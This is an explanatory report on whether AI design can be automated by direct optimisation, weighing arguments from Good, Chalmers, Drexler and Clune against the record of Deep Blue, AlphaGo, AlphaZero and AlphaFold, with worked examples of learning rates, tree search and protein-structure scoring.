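# Can AI design be directly optimised? The record of narrow AI systems and the automation of machine learning research

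## The claim that AI design can be optimised, and the terms it uses

AI design is the work of deciding how to build and train an artificial intelligence (AI) system: its architecture, learning algorithm, data and code, and which ideas to try. People have done most of this work by hand since the field began. Some researchers and philosophers hold that machines could take it over by the same means that let them overtake people at other skilled tasks.

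This report calls those methods direct optimisation, which means improving performance on a task by repeatedly scoring attempts at it and keeping or reinforcing what scores better. Its best-known products are narrow AI systems, which are built for one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue played chess, AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and image generators turn a written description into a picture. Many people had thought each of these tasks required human insight.

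### The argument and its weak points

Put as premises and a conclusion, the claim runs as follows.

1. Systems optimised directly for certain tasks have mastered them, although people once thought that those tasks needed human insight.
2. AI design is also a task, and one can measure its results.
3. Therefore one can optimise AI design too, and so automate it.

The argument is that because some tasks have been optimised, others will be too, and that AI design resembles those tasks in the respect that made optimisation work. This is inductive reasoning and does not prove that AI design can be optimised.

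The cases may be a biased sample, since a list of tasks that optimisation has mastered leaves out those where people tried it and failed. A more serious concern is that people designed the AI system in every case on the list. AlphaZero's developers did not need to play Go well, but they did need to invent AlphaZero. The record therefore supports the view that a machine can master Go without human insight into the game, but not that it can do so without human insight into how to build Go programs.

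The premise about measurement has a different weakness, which is that "measure" covers both easy and hard cases. A program can tell whether a game of Go was won or lost with almost no computing. Scoring a new design for an AI system may take weeks of computing, and the score may only loosely reflect what its makers wanted. For some design decisions, nobody has a way to produce a score.

Automating AI design requires more than optimising it. Optimisation picks the best candidate from a set, but somebody has to draw up the set and decide what counts as best. If a person still does both, optimisation has automated only part of the job.

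### One design decision, worked through

A small example shows what optimising a design involves, and most of the field's basic vocabulary comes in along the way.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, a network might take in a photograph as a list of numbers. Each layer in turn multiplies and adds numbers using the parameters, and the last layer produces a result, such as the probability that the photograph contains a cat. The training loss is a number that measures how wrong the results are on a set of training examples. Training means changing the parameters until the loss is low.

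The usual method is gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer works out how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If θ stands for the parameters and L for the loss, one step is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (slope of L at θ(old)).

The designer has to choose the learning rate, η. Take a toy network with one parameter w and the loss w², which is lowest at w = 0. The slope is 2w, so each step multiplies w by (1 − 2η). With η = 0.1, ten steps bring w down to about 11 percent of its starting value. With η = 0.001, ten steps leave it at 98 percent. With η = 1.1, every step overshoots, and after ten steps w is about six times as far from 0 as when it started. Large networks have billions of parameters and no formula for the best η, so designers try several values.

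Designers judge those values by the loss on validation data, which are examples held back from training, because a network can lower its training loss by memorising the training examples. Suppose a designer trains the same network five times, with learning rates of 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001, and keeps the value that gives the lowest validation loss. The designer has directly optimised a design decision. The five values are the search space, the validation loss is the objective, and each training run with its measurement is one evaluation. To save money, the designer might train on a tenth of the data. The result is then a proxy, a cheaper measurement used in place of the one that matters, and the learning rate it favours may not be the best one for training on all the data.

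A program could also use reinforcement learning to choose which values to try. Reinforcement learning is training by trial, in which actions that lead to a higher reward become more likely. The program proposes a learning rate, receives a higher reward when the validation loss is lower, and shifts its later proposals toward the learning rates that were rewarded more.

A language model could also do this job. It is a neural network trained to predict text, and with enough text and further training it can answer questions and write code. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps using tools. It could write the training script, run it, read the validation loss and decide which learning rate to try next.

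### From settings to research questions

The learning rate belongs to the easiest level of AI design, which covers settings and architecture. Settings, which researchers call hyperparameters, are choices designers make before training. The architecture is the network's structure, meaning how many layers it has and what connects to what. A candidate design at this level is a short list of numbers or a network layout, and a simple program can generate thousands of them.

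Learning algorithms and training code are harder to optimise. Each candidate is a program, such as a replacement for the gradient-descent rule above. Researchers can run it and measure its validation loss, so the premise about measurement still holds. But most random changes to a program break it, and the set of possible programs has no natural limit. A candidate can also score well for an unintended reason, for example because a bug leaks validation examples into the training data.

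The choice of research questions is a level above both of these. It includes whether to work on learning rates at all, or on the data, or on something no one has yet named. Validation loss can't settle this choice, because the worth of a question may depend on what other people build on the answer years later. Success at optimising settings is therefore weak evidence about whether the choice of questions can be optimised, and a claim that "AI can design AI" means little unless it is clear which level is meant.

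Either a specialist system or a general model could automate AI design, and the test is different for each. A specialist, optimised for AI design much as AlphaZero was for Go, has to beat human designers within the range of designs that people let it search. For a general model, whose broad ability includes AI design, the test is whether ability gained elsewhere carries over to research.

### Good and Chalmers: design as one ability among others

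The literature on the general route is older. In its classic statement, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This loop, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, is now called recursive self-improvement.

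The inference follows because the definition already assumes that the machine is better at design, but it does not explain how anyone would build the first such machine. Good thought that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Only the later machines would have machine designers, of whom he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His account therefore relies on human insight for the difficult first step, which makes it quite different from the argument that optimisation can replace that insight.

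Good's idea still shapes the discussion. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cites it alongside coding models that debug themselves, and reports a survey in which 23 of 25 experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The survey was small and measured opinions about what is possible.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identifies the key premise as the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems need not be better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns, a 10 percent gain in one generation yields 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent,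 and so on. Compounded, these gains never exceed about 21 percent in total, however many generations follow.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that even among people, fairly small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what they design, and gives the example of Alan Turing and an average person. But one comparison between two people is weak evidence for a claim about every generation of machines.

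His more useful step was to take general intelligence out of the argument. Let G(x) measure a particular capacity of a system x, such as programming ability, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x could create. G is self-amplifying if people can create a system with more G than they have themselves and if, among the systems that follow, any system that exceeds another in G by some ratio also exceeds it in G′ by at least that ratio. If the first machine has δ times the G of its human makers, it can then create a successor with at least δ times its own G. The successor can do the same, so n generations of machines can reach at least δⁿ times the human level. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

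A system that specialises in programming could in principle start this loop without broad intelligence. Programming ability might then rise sharply while the ability to solve scientific problems stayed the same. Chalmers treats the correlation between such capacities as an open question. He also doubts that the loop is likely to start far below the human level, since humans are the clearest case of a system able to amplify intelligence in this way.

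The loop might also stall at a local maximum, a design that no small change improves although better designs exist elsewhere. Chalmers replies that the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions, and so many ways forward, and that designers can jump to a promising region as well as improve a design step by step. The reply has merit, but designers must judge which region is promising, and that is more like choosing a research question than tuning a learning rate.

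### Drexler and Clune: replacing the designer piece by piece

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how AI could improve without an all-round machine. It treats AI research and development as a set of loosely connected technical tasks, such as architecture search, benchmark development and chip design, none of which requires competence at everything. Machines can take over these tasks one at a time, and AI technology as a whole then improves faster without any single system improving itself. On this view, the process might produce general-purpose agents, but it can run without them.

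Drexler supports this with a syllogism. It assumes that advances in AI will allow the gradual automation of all human tasks. The parts of AI research that machines do not yet do are human tasks, so advances in AI will allow the automation of those as well. The argument is valid, but anyone who doubts that a machine can choose good research questions will reject the assumption, because it already includes that task. The syllogism therefore does not resolve the disagreement, and only actual cases can shift it.

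Drexler gave two examples in a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described systems trained by reinforcement learning that assembled neural networks better than human designers could. He also recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), another labour-intensive design task, would require human judgement. A DeepMind paper then showed how to outperform people at it.

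These cases concern settings and architecture, and Drexler acknowledged in his 2019 report that people still had to define the search spaces. He expected that work, along with fundamental innovations, to depend on human insight for some time. He thought partial automation could still matter a great deal because it would let researchers implement and test their own ideas much faster.

The computer scientist Jeff Clune comes closest to the argument from the record in *AI-GAs* (2019), where he argues that learned solutions tend to replace hand-designed ones throughout machine learning. His clearest example is computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, with poor results. They then designed detectors for edges and textures by hand, and had a learning algorithm work out how best to use them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power for an algorithm to learn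 the whole system, which performed better and carried over to more tasks.

Clune expects the same to happen to the parts of machine learning systems. He lists dozens of parts, including learning rates, that researchers have built by hand and that a search might discover instead. Combining these parts by hand is hard because one that works well with some may fail with others. The ambitious efforts he cites combined roughly six to thirteen parts, while general AI might need dozens or hundreds. He proposes instead an "AI-generating algorithm" with three components. Two are forms of meta-learning, in which an outer optimisation improves how an inner system learns. One of these searches for architectures and the other for learning algorithms. The third component generates the environments in which the systems learn.

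The history of vision is good evidence that learning can replace hand-made parts once a task has a score. Throughout that history, though, people chose recognising objects in photographs as the problem to solve and supplied the labels that made scoring possible. Clune would have to automate the choice of problem as well, by generating environments, and he describes this component as the hardest and least studied of the three. He also points to Darwinian evolution, an unintelligent process that produced human minds. Evolution proves that such a process can work, but it gives little reassurance about the resources required, since Clune grants that it took "unfathomable amounts of computation". He thought his route was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but allowed that either might.

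### The general route returns

Language models have since given the general route a practical form, because a model trained on general text and code can write and run experiments even though nobody built it for AI design. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2026, says that AI research consists largely of finding optimisations in software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces to models. It adds that much of this reduces to software engineering, at which models have become highly competent, and that the large American laboratories have made automating it an explicit goal. The essay treats these points as reasonable assumptions and spends little time defending them. They fit work on training code well, but they fit the choice of research questions much less well. Even if much of the work is software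 engineering, the rest could still limit the speed of progress.

Sceptics, as Hyperdimensional reports them, point to diminishing returns, since each further gain in reliability seems to take about ten times as much computing power as the last. Optimists answer that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed. They cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, that a laboratory's efficiency gains make the same computing power go about four times as far each year. This is a company head's estimate, and it describes research that people directed. If it is right, there were still plenty of improvements to find, but it doesn't show how many of them machines could find without people.

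## Chess and Go: search, then self-play

Board games have the longest record of machines overtaking people. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, a year after losing to him 4–2. Its builders had programmed most of its chess knowledge by hand. Twenty years later AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, started with only the rules and learned the rest by playing against itself. AlphaZero is therefore a much stronger example of direct optimisation than Deep Blue.

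### Deep Blue: fast search and hand-written knowledge

The possible continuations of a game form a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position, which has branches of its own. A perfect player would follow every branch to the end of the game, but the tree is far too large for that. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and about 80 moves per game, which gives more than 10¹²³ possible sequences.

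A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead and then estimates which side is better off. It assumes that each player will choose the move that is best for that player, and works backwards from the estimates to choose its next move. Alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has examined move A and found that the opponent's best reply leaves the program 0.3 points ahead. It then examines one reply to move B and finds that it leaves the program 1 point behind. The opponent could always pick that reply, so B is worth at most −1, which is less than A, and the program skips the other replies to B.

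The estimates come from an evaluation function, which in programs of this family is a weighted sum:

value = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a feature of the position, and each w is the number of points that feature is worth. If an extra pawn counts for one point and an exposed king for minus half a point, a player with both is half a point ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the features in Stockfish, an open-source program that won the main computer chess championship in 2016. They include material, pawn structure, king safety and the mobility of the pieces. People chose the features and set the weights by a mixture of manual and automatic tuning. Stockfish also normally used an opening book of prepared first moves and tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces left. Deep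 Blue was built in a very similar way.

Deep Blue stood out for its speed, which came from chips IBM had built only to search and evaluate chess positions. Their designer, Hsu (1999), reports in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The 1997 machine had 480 of them. Coordinating so many chips greatly reduced their combined speed, but the machine still searched between 100 and 200 million positions per second. Hsu expected that a new design could reach about 30 million on a single chip, which might be enough for a desktop computer to beat the world champion.

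Automatic tuning of the weights is the only part of this that fits the definition of direct optimisation, and it was limited to adjusting the importance of features people had already thought of.

### AlphaGo: learning to judge a position

Programs took much longer to master Go. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are around 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. The bigger obstacle was the evaluation function. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning, but Go stones all have the same value, and a group's strength can depend on the whole board. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in games, no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn how to evaluate positions instead.

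DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to reduce the breadth and depth of the search tree. A policy network gave every legal move a probability, so the search could concentrate on a few of them. A value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search could stop before the end of the game.

Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57 percent of the expert moves in positions held back from training, compared with 44.4 percent for the best result from other groups. They then improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning, in which it played against its own earlier versions with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, the copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original network.

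The value network was harder to train. Trained on complete human games, it memorised the results. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same winner, so the network could score well without learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, after which the two errors were almost equal, at about 0.23.

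AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a professional on a full-sized board. People had expected that to take at least another decade. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

The policy network improved by reinforcement learning played better on its own, but AlphaGo as a whole played better with the network that imitated people. The team guessed that human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. This result bears directly on AI design because a component's own playing strength was a poor proxy for its value inside the system, and the team learned this only by testing the whole system.

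### How the tree search chooses a move

AlphaGo and its successors use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a search tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the record of every move along the path. The first AlphaGo also played a quick game to the end from the new position, called a rollout, and combined the outcome with the network's estimate. Later versions did not use rollouts.

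The program has to decide which move each simulation should follow. The exact rule in AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, appears in the 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. At each position on the way down, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits).

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move. P is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. "Visits" is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and "total visits" is the sum of visits over all the moves available in the position. The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets. A move therefore scores well if its average result is high, or if the network gave it a high probability and few simulations have tried it.

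Take a position with three moves, 16 visits in total and c = 1. The square root of 16 is 4.

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.55 + 0.5 × 4/13 = 0.70 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.45 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.75 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.60 |

The search tries B next, although A has the better average, because B has had only three visits. Suppose this simulation ends in a position that the network values at 0.3. B's average falls to about 0.41 and its score to 0.66. A's score is now 0.71, so the following simulation goes to A. When the time for the move runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

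Averaging also suits neural networks better than alpha-beta search does, because a network sometimes misjudges a position badly. Alpha-beta search passes the most extreme estimates up to the root, including the mistaken ones, whereas errors tend to cancel out in an average over many positions. Silver and colleagues suggest this as one reason why Monte Carlo tree search worked in chess when combined with a neural network, although earlier chess programs based on it had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs.

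### AlphaGo Zero: the self-play loop

Unlike AlphaGo, which started from human games, AlphaGo Zero used none. It also merged the policy and value networks into a single network that outputs a list of move probabilities, p, and an expected result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.

Training began with random parameters, so the first games were random play. The program played both sides and ran 1,600 simulations before each move. For every position it stored two things. One was π, the search's verdict on each move, which for the first 30 moves of a game was simply the move's share of the visits. The other was z, the final result of the game for the player whose turn it was. Gradient descent then adjusted the network to lower the loss

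l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second, summed over all the moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. In the last term, θ is the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and k is a small constant. This term keeps the parameters from growing large, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training data.

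If the search in the table had stopped after its 16 visits, π would have been 75 percent for A, 19 percent for B and 6 percent for C. The network had given them 50, 30 and 20 percent. The second term comes to about 0.85 and would fall to its minimum of about 0.70 if the network matched the search exactly. Training therefore raises the probability the network gives to A. If the network had predicted a result of 0.2 and the player then won, the first term would be 0.64, and training would raise the prediction for similar positions.

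The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own. The network learns to propose immediately the moves that the search took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next round of search starts from these better proposals. Search still added a great deal at the end of training, when the final network rated 3,055 Elo without it and 5,185 with it. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75 percent of the time. Game results provide a check on the network's predictions because the rules alone determine the winner.

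AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

To test whether human examples helped, Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate expert games. This network played better at first and predicted human moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training and finished stronger.

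Much of what AlphaGo Zero found was already familiar, including standard corner sequences that professionals use, but it later came to favour variations that nobody had known. It also learned things in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about "ladders", long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

### AlphaZero and the argument over Stockfish

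AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game but used the same algorithm, architecture and settings, apart from the amount of random exploration. The chess network trained on 44 million games in nine hours. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), chips made for neural networks, to generate the games and 64 newer TPUs to train the network. A single first-generation TPU would have needed about five years to generate the games.

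After four hours of training, AlphaZero was rated above Stockfish. ChessBase's *The future is here AlphaZero learns chess* reported that it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but it was much better at choosing which positions to search.

Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought the result by itself meant little, according to a statement Pineta copied to a chess forum (*Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*). Each program had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's authors had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend more time on them, and the fixed minute made that work useless. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported the same complaint and added that most competitions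 give each player a total amount of time for the game. Romstad also pointed out that the version of Stockfish was a year old and ran with more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested. The chess site chess24 reported that others criticised giving Stockfish only one gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already examined.

These were fair criticisms, and DeepMind answered most of them with a rematch. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish used its championship configuration, which the Chessprogramming wiki gives as 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, and endgame tables. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won when Stockfish had an opening book.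 Chess for All Ages (2019), a blog that reprints captions from the paper, lists further matches against what was then the newest Stockfish and from a range of set opening positions.

Stockfish did better under the improved conditions of the rematch. Counting each draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64 percent in the first match and about 57 percent in the rematch, so its lead fell from roughly 100 Elo points to about 50. The programs also ran on different kinds of chip, so neither match compared them on equal computing power. Still, Stockfish clearly lost the rematch, although the objections to the first match had implied that it might win a fair one.

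### What people still had to supply

The table sets out who or what supplied each part of these programs.

| Part of the program | Deep Blue, 1997 | AlphaGo, 2016 | AlphaZero, 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging positions | Hand-chosen features, partly tuned weights | Learned, plus rollouts using simple patterns | Learned |
| Opening knowledge | Prepared book | Learned from human games and self-play | Learned from self-play |
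| Rules of the game | People | People | People |
| Network architecture | No network | People | People |
| Training method | Little training | People | People |

In the first two rows, optimisation replaced human insight into the game, a shift that the computer scientist Richard Sutton generalised in 2019 as "the bitter lesson". Silver and colleagues list all the chess knowledge AlphaZero was given, which included no advice on how to play well. It had the rules, a grid-shaped encoding of the board and of the 4,672 possible ways to move a piece, the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum game length. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a Go position. AlphaZero did not use this fact, and it still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

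People still did the work in the last two rows, which is the work that matters for AI design. DeepMind's researchers took AlphaGo Zero's architecture from the best image-recognition networks of the time and measured how much it improved play. Replacing the older network design with the newer one added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. A 600-point lead means winning about 97 percent of games. The final AlphaGo Zero stood about 1,450 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. These figures come from different tests, so we cannot simply subtract one from the other, but they suggest that better network design by people accounted for a large part of the improvement.

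People also devised the self-play loop and revised its details between versions. AlphaGo Zero, for example, replaced the network generating its games only when a new one won more than 55 percent of 400 test games. The researchers removed this step from AlphaZero and updated one network continuously.

In one small exception, a program chose the settings of AlphaGo Zero's tree search to maximise playing strength. It used Gaussian process optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of the settings tried so far and uses it to pick promising ones to try next. This directly optimised a design decision, much like the choice of a learning rate, and it was practical because games take little computing to score, unlike trial runs of a large AI system.

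### A hidden weakness, and lessons for grandmasters

Programs trained by self-play can also have weaknesses that do not show in their results. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by steering KataGo into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

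The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without retraining, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided and win consistently. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. A likely explanation is that a program playing itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side exploits them and training does little to remove them. The program was trained to beat copies of itself, as a proxy for playing well against anyone. This proxy worked very well for ordinary opponents but poorly for an opponent optimised to find the program's weaknesses.

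*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, including some that seem to go beyond existing human knowledge. The researchers showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. The group was small, and solving chosen positions is easier than winning games with the ideas behind them. Still, the study is evidence that a system can reach useful ideas without human insight and that experts can then learn some of them. The researchers needed a separate method to extract the concepts because AlphaZero was trained to win, not to explain its play.

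## Protein structures and images: learning from data

AlphaZero could play as many training games as it needed, and the rules determined who won each one. Protein structures and pictures cannot be produced and scored this way. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned mainly from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and text-to-image generators learned from captioned pictures, most of them made by people. The examples therefore had to serve as both the material the systems learned from and the standard for scoring their outputs.

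### The structure prediction problem and its blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are linked, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. The structure prediction problem is to predict the positions of a protein's atoms from the order of its residues. Researchers had worked on this problem for more than 50 years when *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described AlphaFold 2. Measuring a single structure takes months to years in the laboratory. Laboratories had by then determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew billions of protein sequences.

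Earlier methods either simulated the physical forces between atoms, which took too much computing for even medium-sized proteins, or used evidence from evolution. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes, although their sequences differ. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so two positions that change together across many species are probably close together in the folded protein.

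The field also had an unusually good test. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has run every two years since 1994, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. Its organisers describe the procedure in Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. They collect proteins whose structures laboratories have solved or are about to solve but have not made public, so no system can have trained on the answers. They then send out the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to return predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures.

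The main measure is GDT_TS, short for global distance test total score. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and look at one carbon atom in each residue. They count how many of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* sets out, the score is the average of the four percentages:

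GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

If 60 of a protein's 100 residues fall within 1 Å, 80 within 2 Å, 92 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å, the score is 83. A score above 50 usually means the overall path of the chain is right. The organisers treated about 90 as the practical ceiling because measured structures also contain errors.

### From sequence to structure in AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for sequences related to that of the protein whose structure it has to predict. It lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each related protein and one column for each position in the chain. It also looks up measured structures of close relatives, if any exist, to use as templates.

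The network then works on two tables. One holds the alignment, and the other holds a list of numbers for every pair of residues, describing how the two relate. A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, updates both tables and passes information between them. A block updates the entry for a pair of positions by multiplying features of the two alignment columns row by row and adding up the products, so positions that vary together can produce a strong signal. Information passes back to the alignment through attention, an operation that computes how much each item in a table should draw on each of the others. The pair table adjusts these amounts, so the information it holds about two residues affects how the network updates the alignment.

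The pair table must also describe a structure that can exist in three dimensions. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A can't be more than 11 Å from C. Each block therefore updates the A–C entry using the A–B and B–C entries, and does the same for every other triangle of residues.

The structure module then treats each residue as a rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way. The module moves and turns them in a series of small updates, using the pair table and the protein's own row of the alignment. It allows gaps to open in the chain so that every part of the protein can adjust at the same time. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another.

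The system then feeds the result back to the start of the network and repeats the process, a step called recycling. To track how the predicted structure changed, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module to read out a structure after each of the 48 blocks, on each of four passes. For one bacterial protein, the network produced the right shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the structure several times and needed nearly the full depth of the network.

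Along with the coordinates, AlphaFold 2 outputs a confidence score between 0 and 100 for each residue. The network learned during training to predict how well the distances around that residue would match the measured ones. Across 10,795 protein chains, a chain's average confidence had a correlation of 0.76 with its true accuracy. The team trained five versions of the network and used the most confident prediction for each protein.

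The main training loss compares predicted and true atom positions from the viewpoint of each residue in turn:

loss = average over i and j of min(dᵢⱼ, cap).

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom j, after aligning predicted residue i with true residue i. The cap keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the average. Since the alignment is repeated for every residue, the network has to get the surroundings of each one right.

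The true positions came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. Jumper and colleagues used structures released up to 30 April 2018. They then had a trained network predict the structures of about 356,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of predicted and measured structures. This considerably improved accuracy. As in self-play, the system produced some of its own training data, but no rule confirmed that a predicted structure was correct, so they had to rely on the network's own confidence estimates to filter the predictions.

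### The result in 2020

AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) puts the best CASP score at around 40 in 2016 and just under 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold entered. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Other groups beat it on only four targets. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 on the hardest proteins, while the second-best predictions scored below 60. It also reports that one assessor, who didn't yet know whose predictions they were, said the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had cheated.

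The result also held outside the contest. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å on 3,144 protein chains that entered the Protein Data Bank after the training cut-off and had no close relative in the training set. This error was measured over whole chains, so it also includes mistakes in how separate parts of the protein fit together.

### People redesigned the system by trial and measurement

Gradient descent set the parameters of AlphaFold 2, but a human team designed the whole architecture, from the two tables to the recycling. The history of that design work is unusually well documented.

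The first AlphaFold used a type of network then common in image recognition. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* reports that it had 220 blocks and 21 million parameters, and was trained on roughly 29,000 proteins. *Before and after AlphaFold2* explains that the network predicted the distances between residues and the angles along the chain, and a separate gradient descent stage then searched for a structure that fitted these predictions. The system won the hardest category at CASP13 in 2018. But Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Folding into Greatness* quotes John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, as saying the predictions were "far below what experimentalists needed to trust it".

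According to the slides of Jumper's Nobel lecture (2024), *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, the team then set the evolutionary data aside for a time and worked on building physics into the network, which forced them to throw away their highly tuned system. Around October 2018 they fed the old network's distance predictions into an early structure module. The combination scored about 2 GDT points worse than the published AlphaFold, but they carried on with it because it suggested that one network could be trained all the way from sequence to coordinates. They then started again on the evolutionary data, using attention to work alternately along and across the alignment, which worked better almost at once.

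A search that accepted only higher scores would have discarded the October 2018 version. Looser searches keep some lower-scoring candidates, but there must be a reason to keep this one and drop the others. The team's reason came from their understanding of what end-to-end training would make possible.

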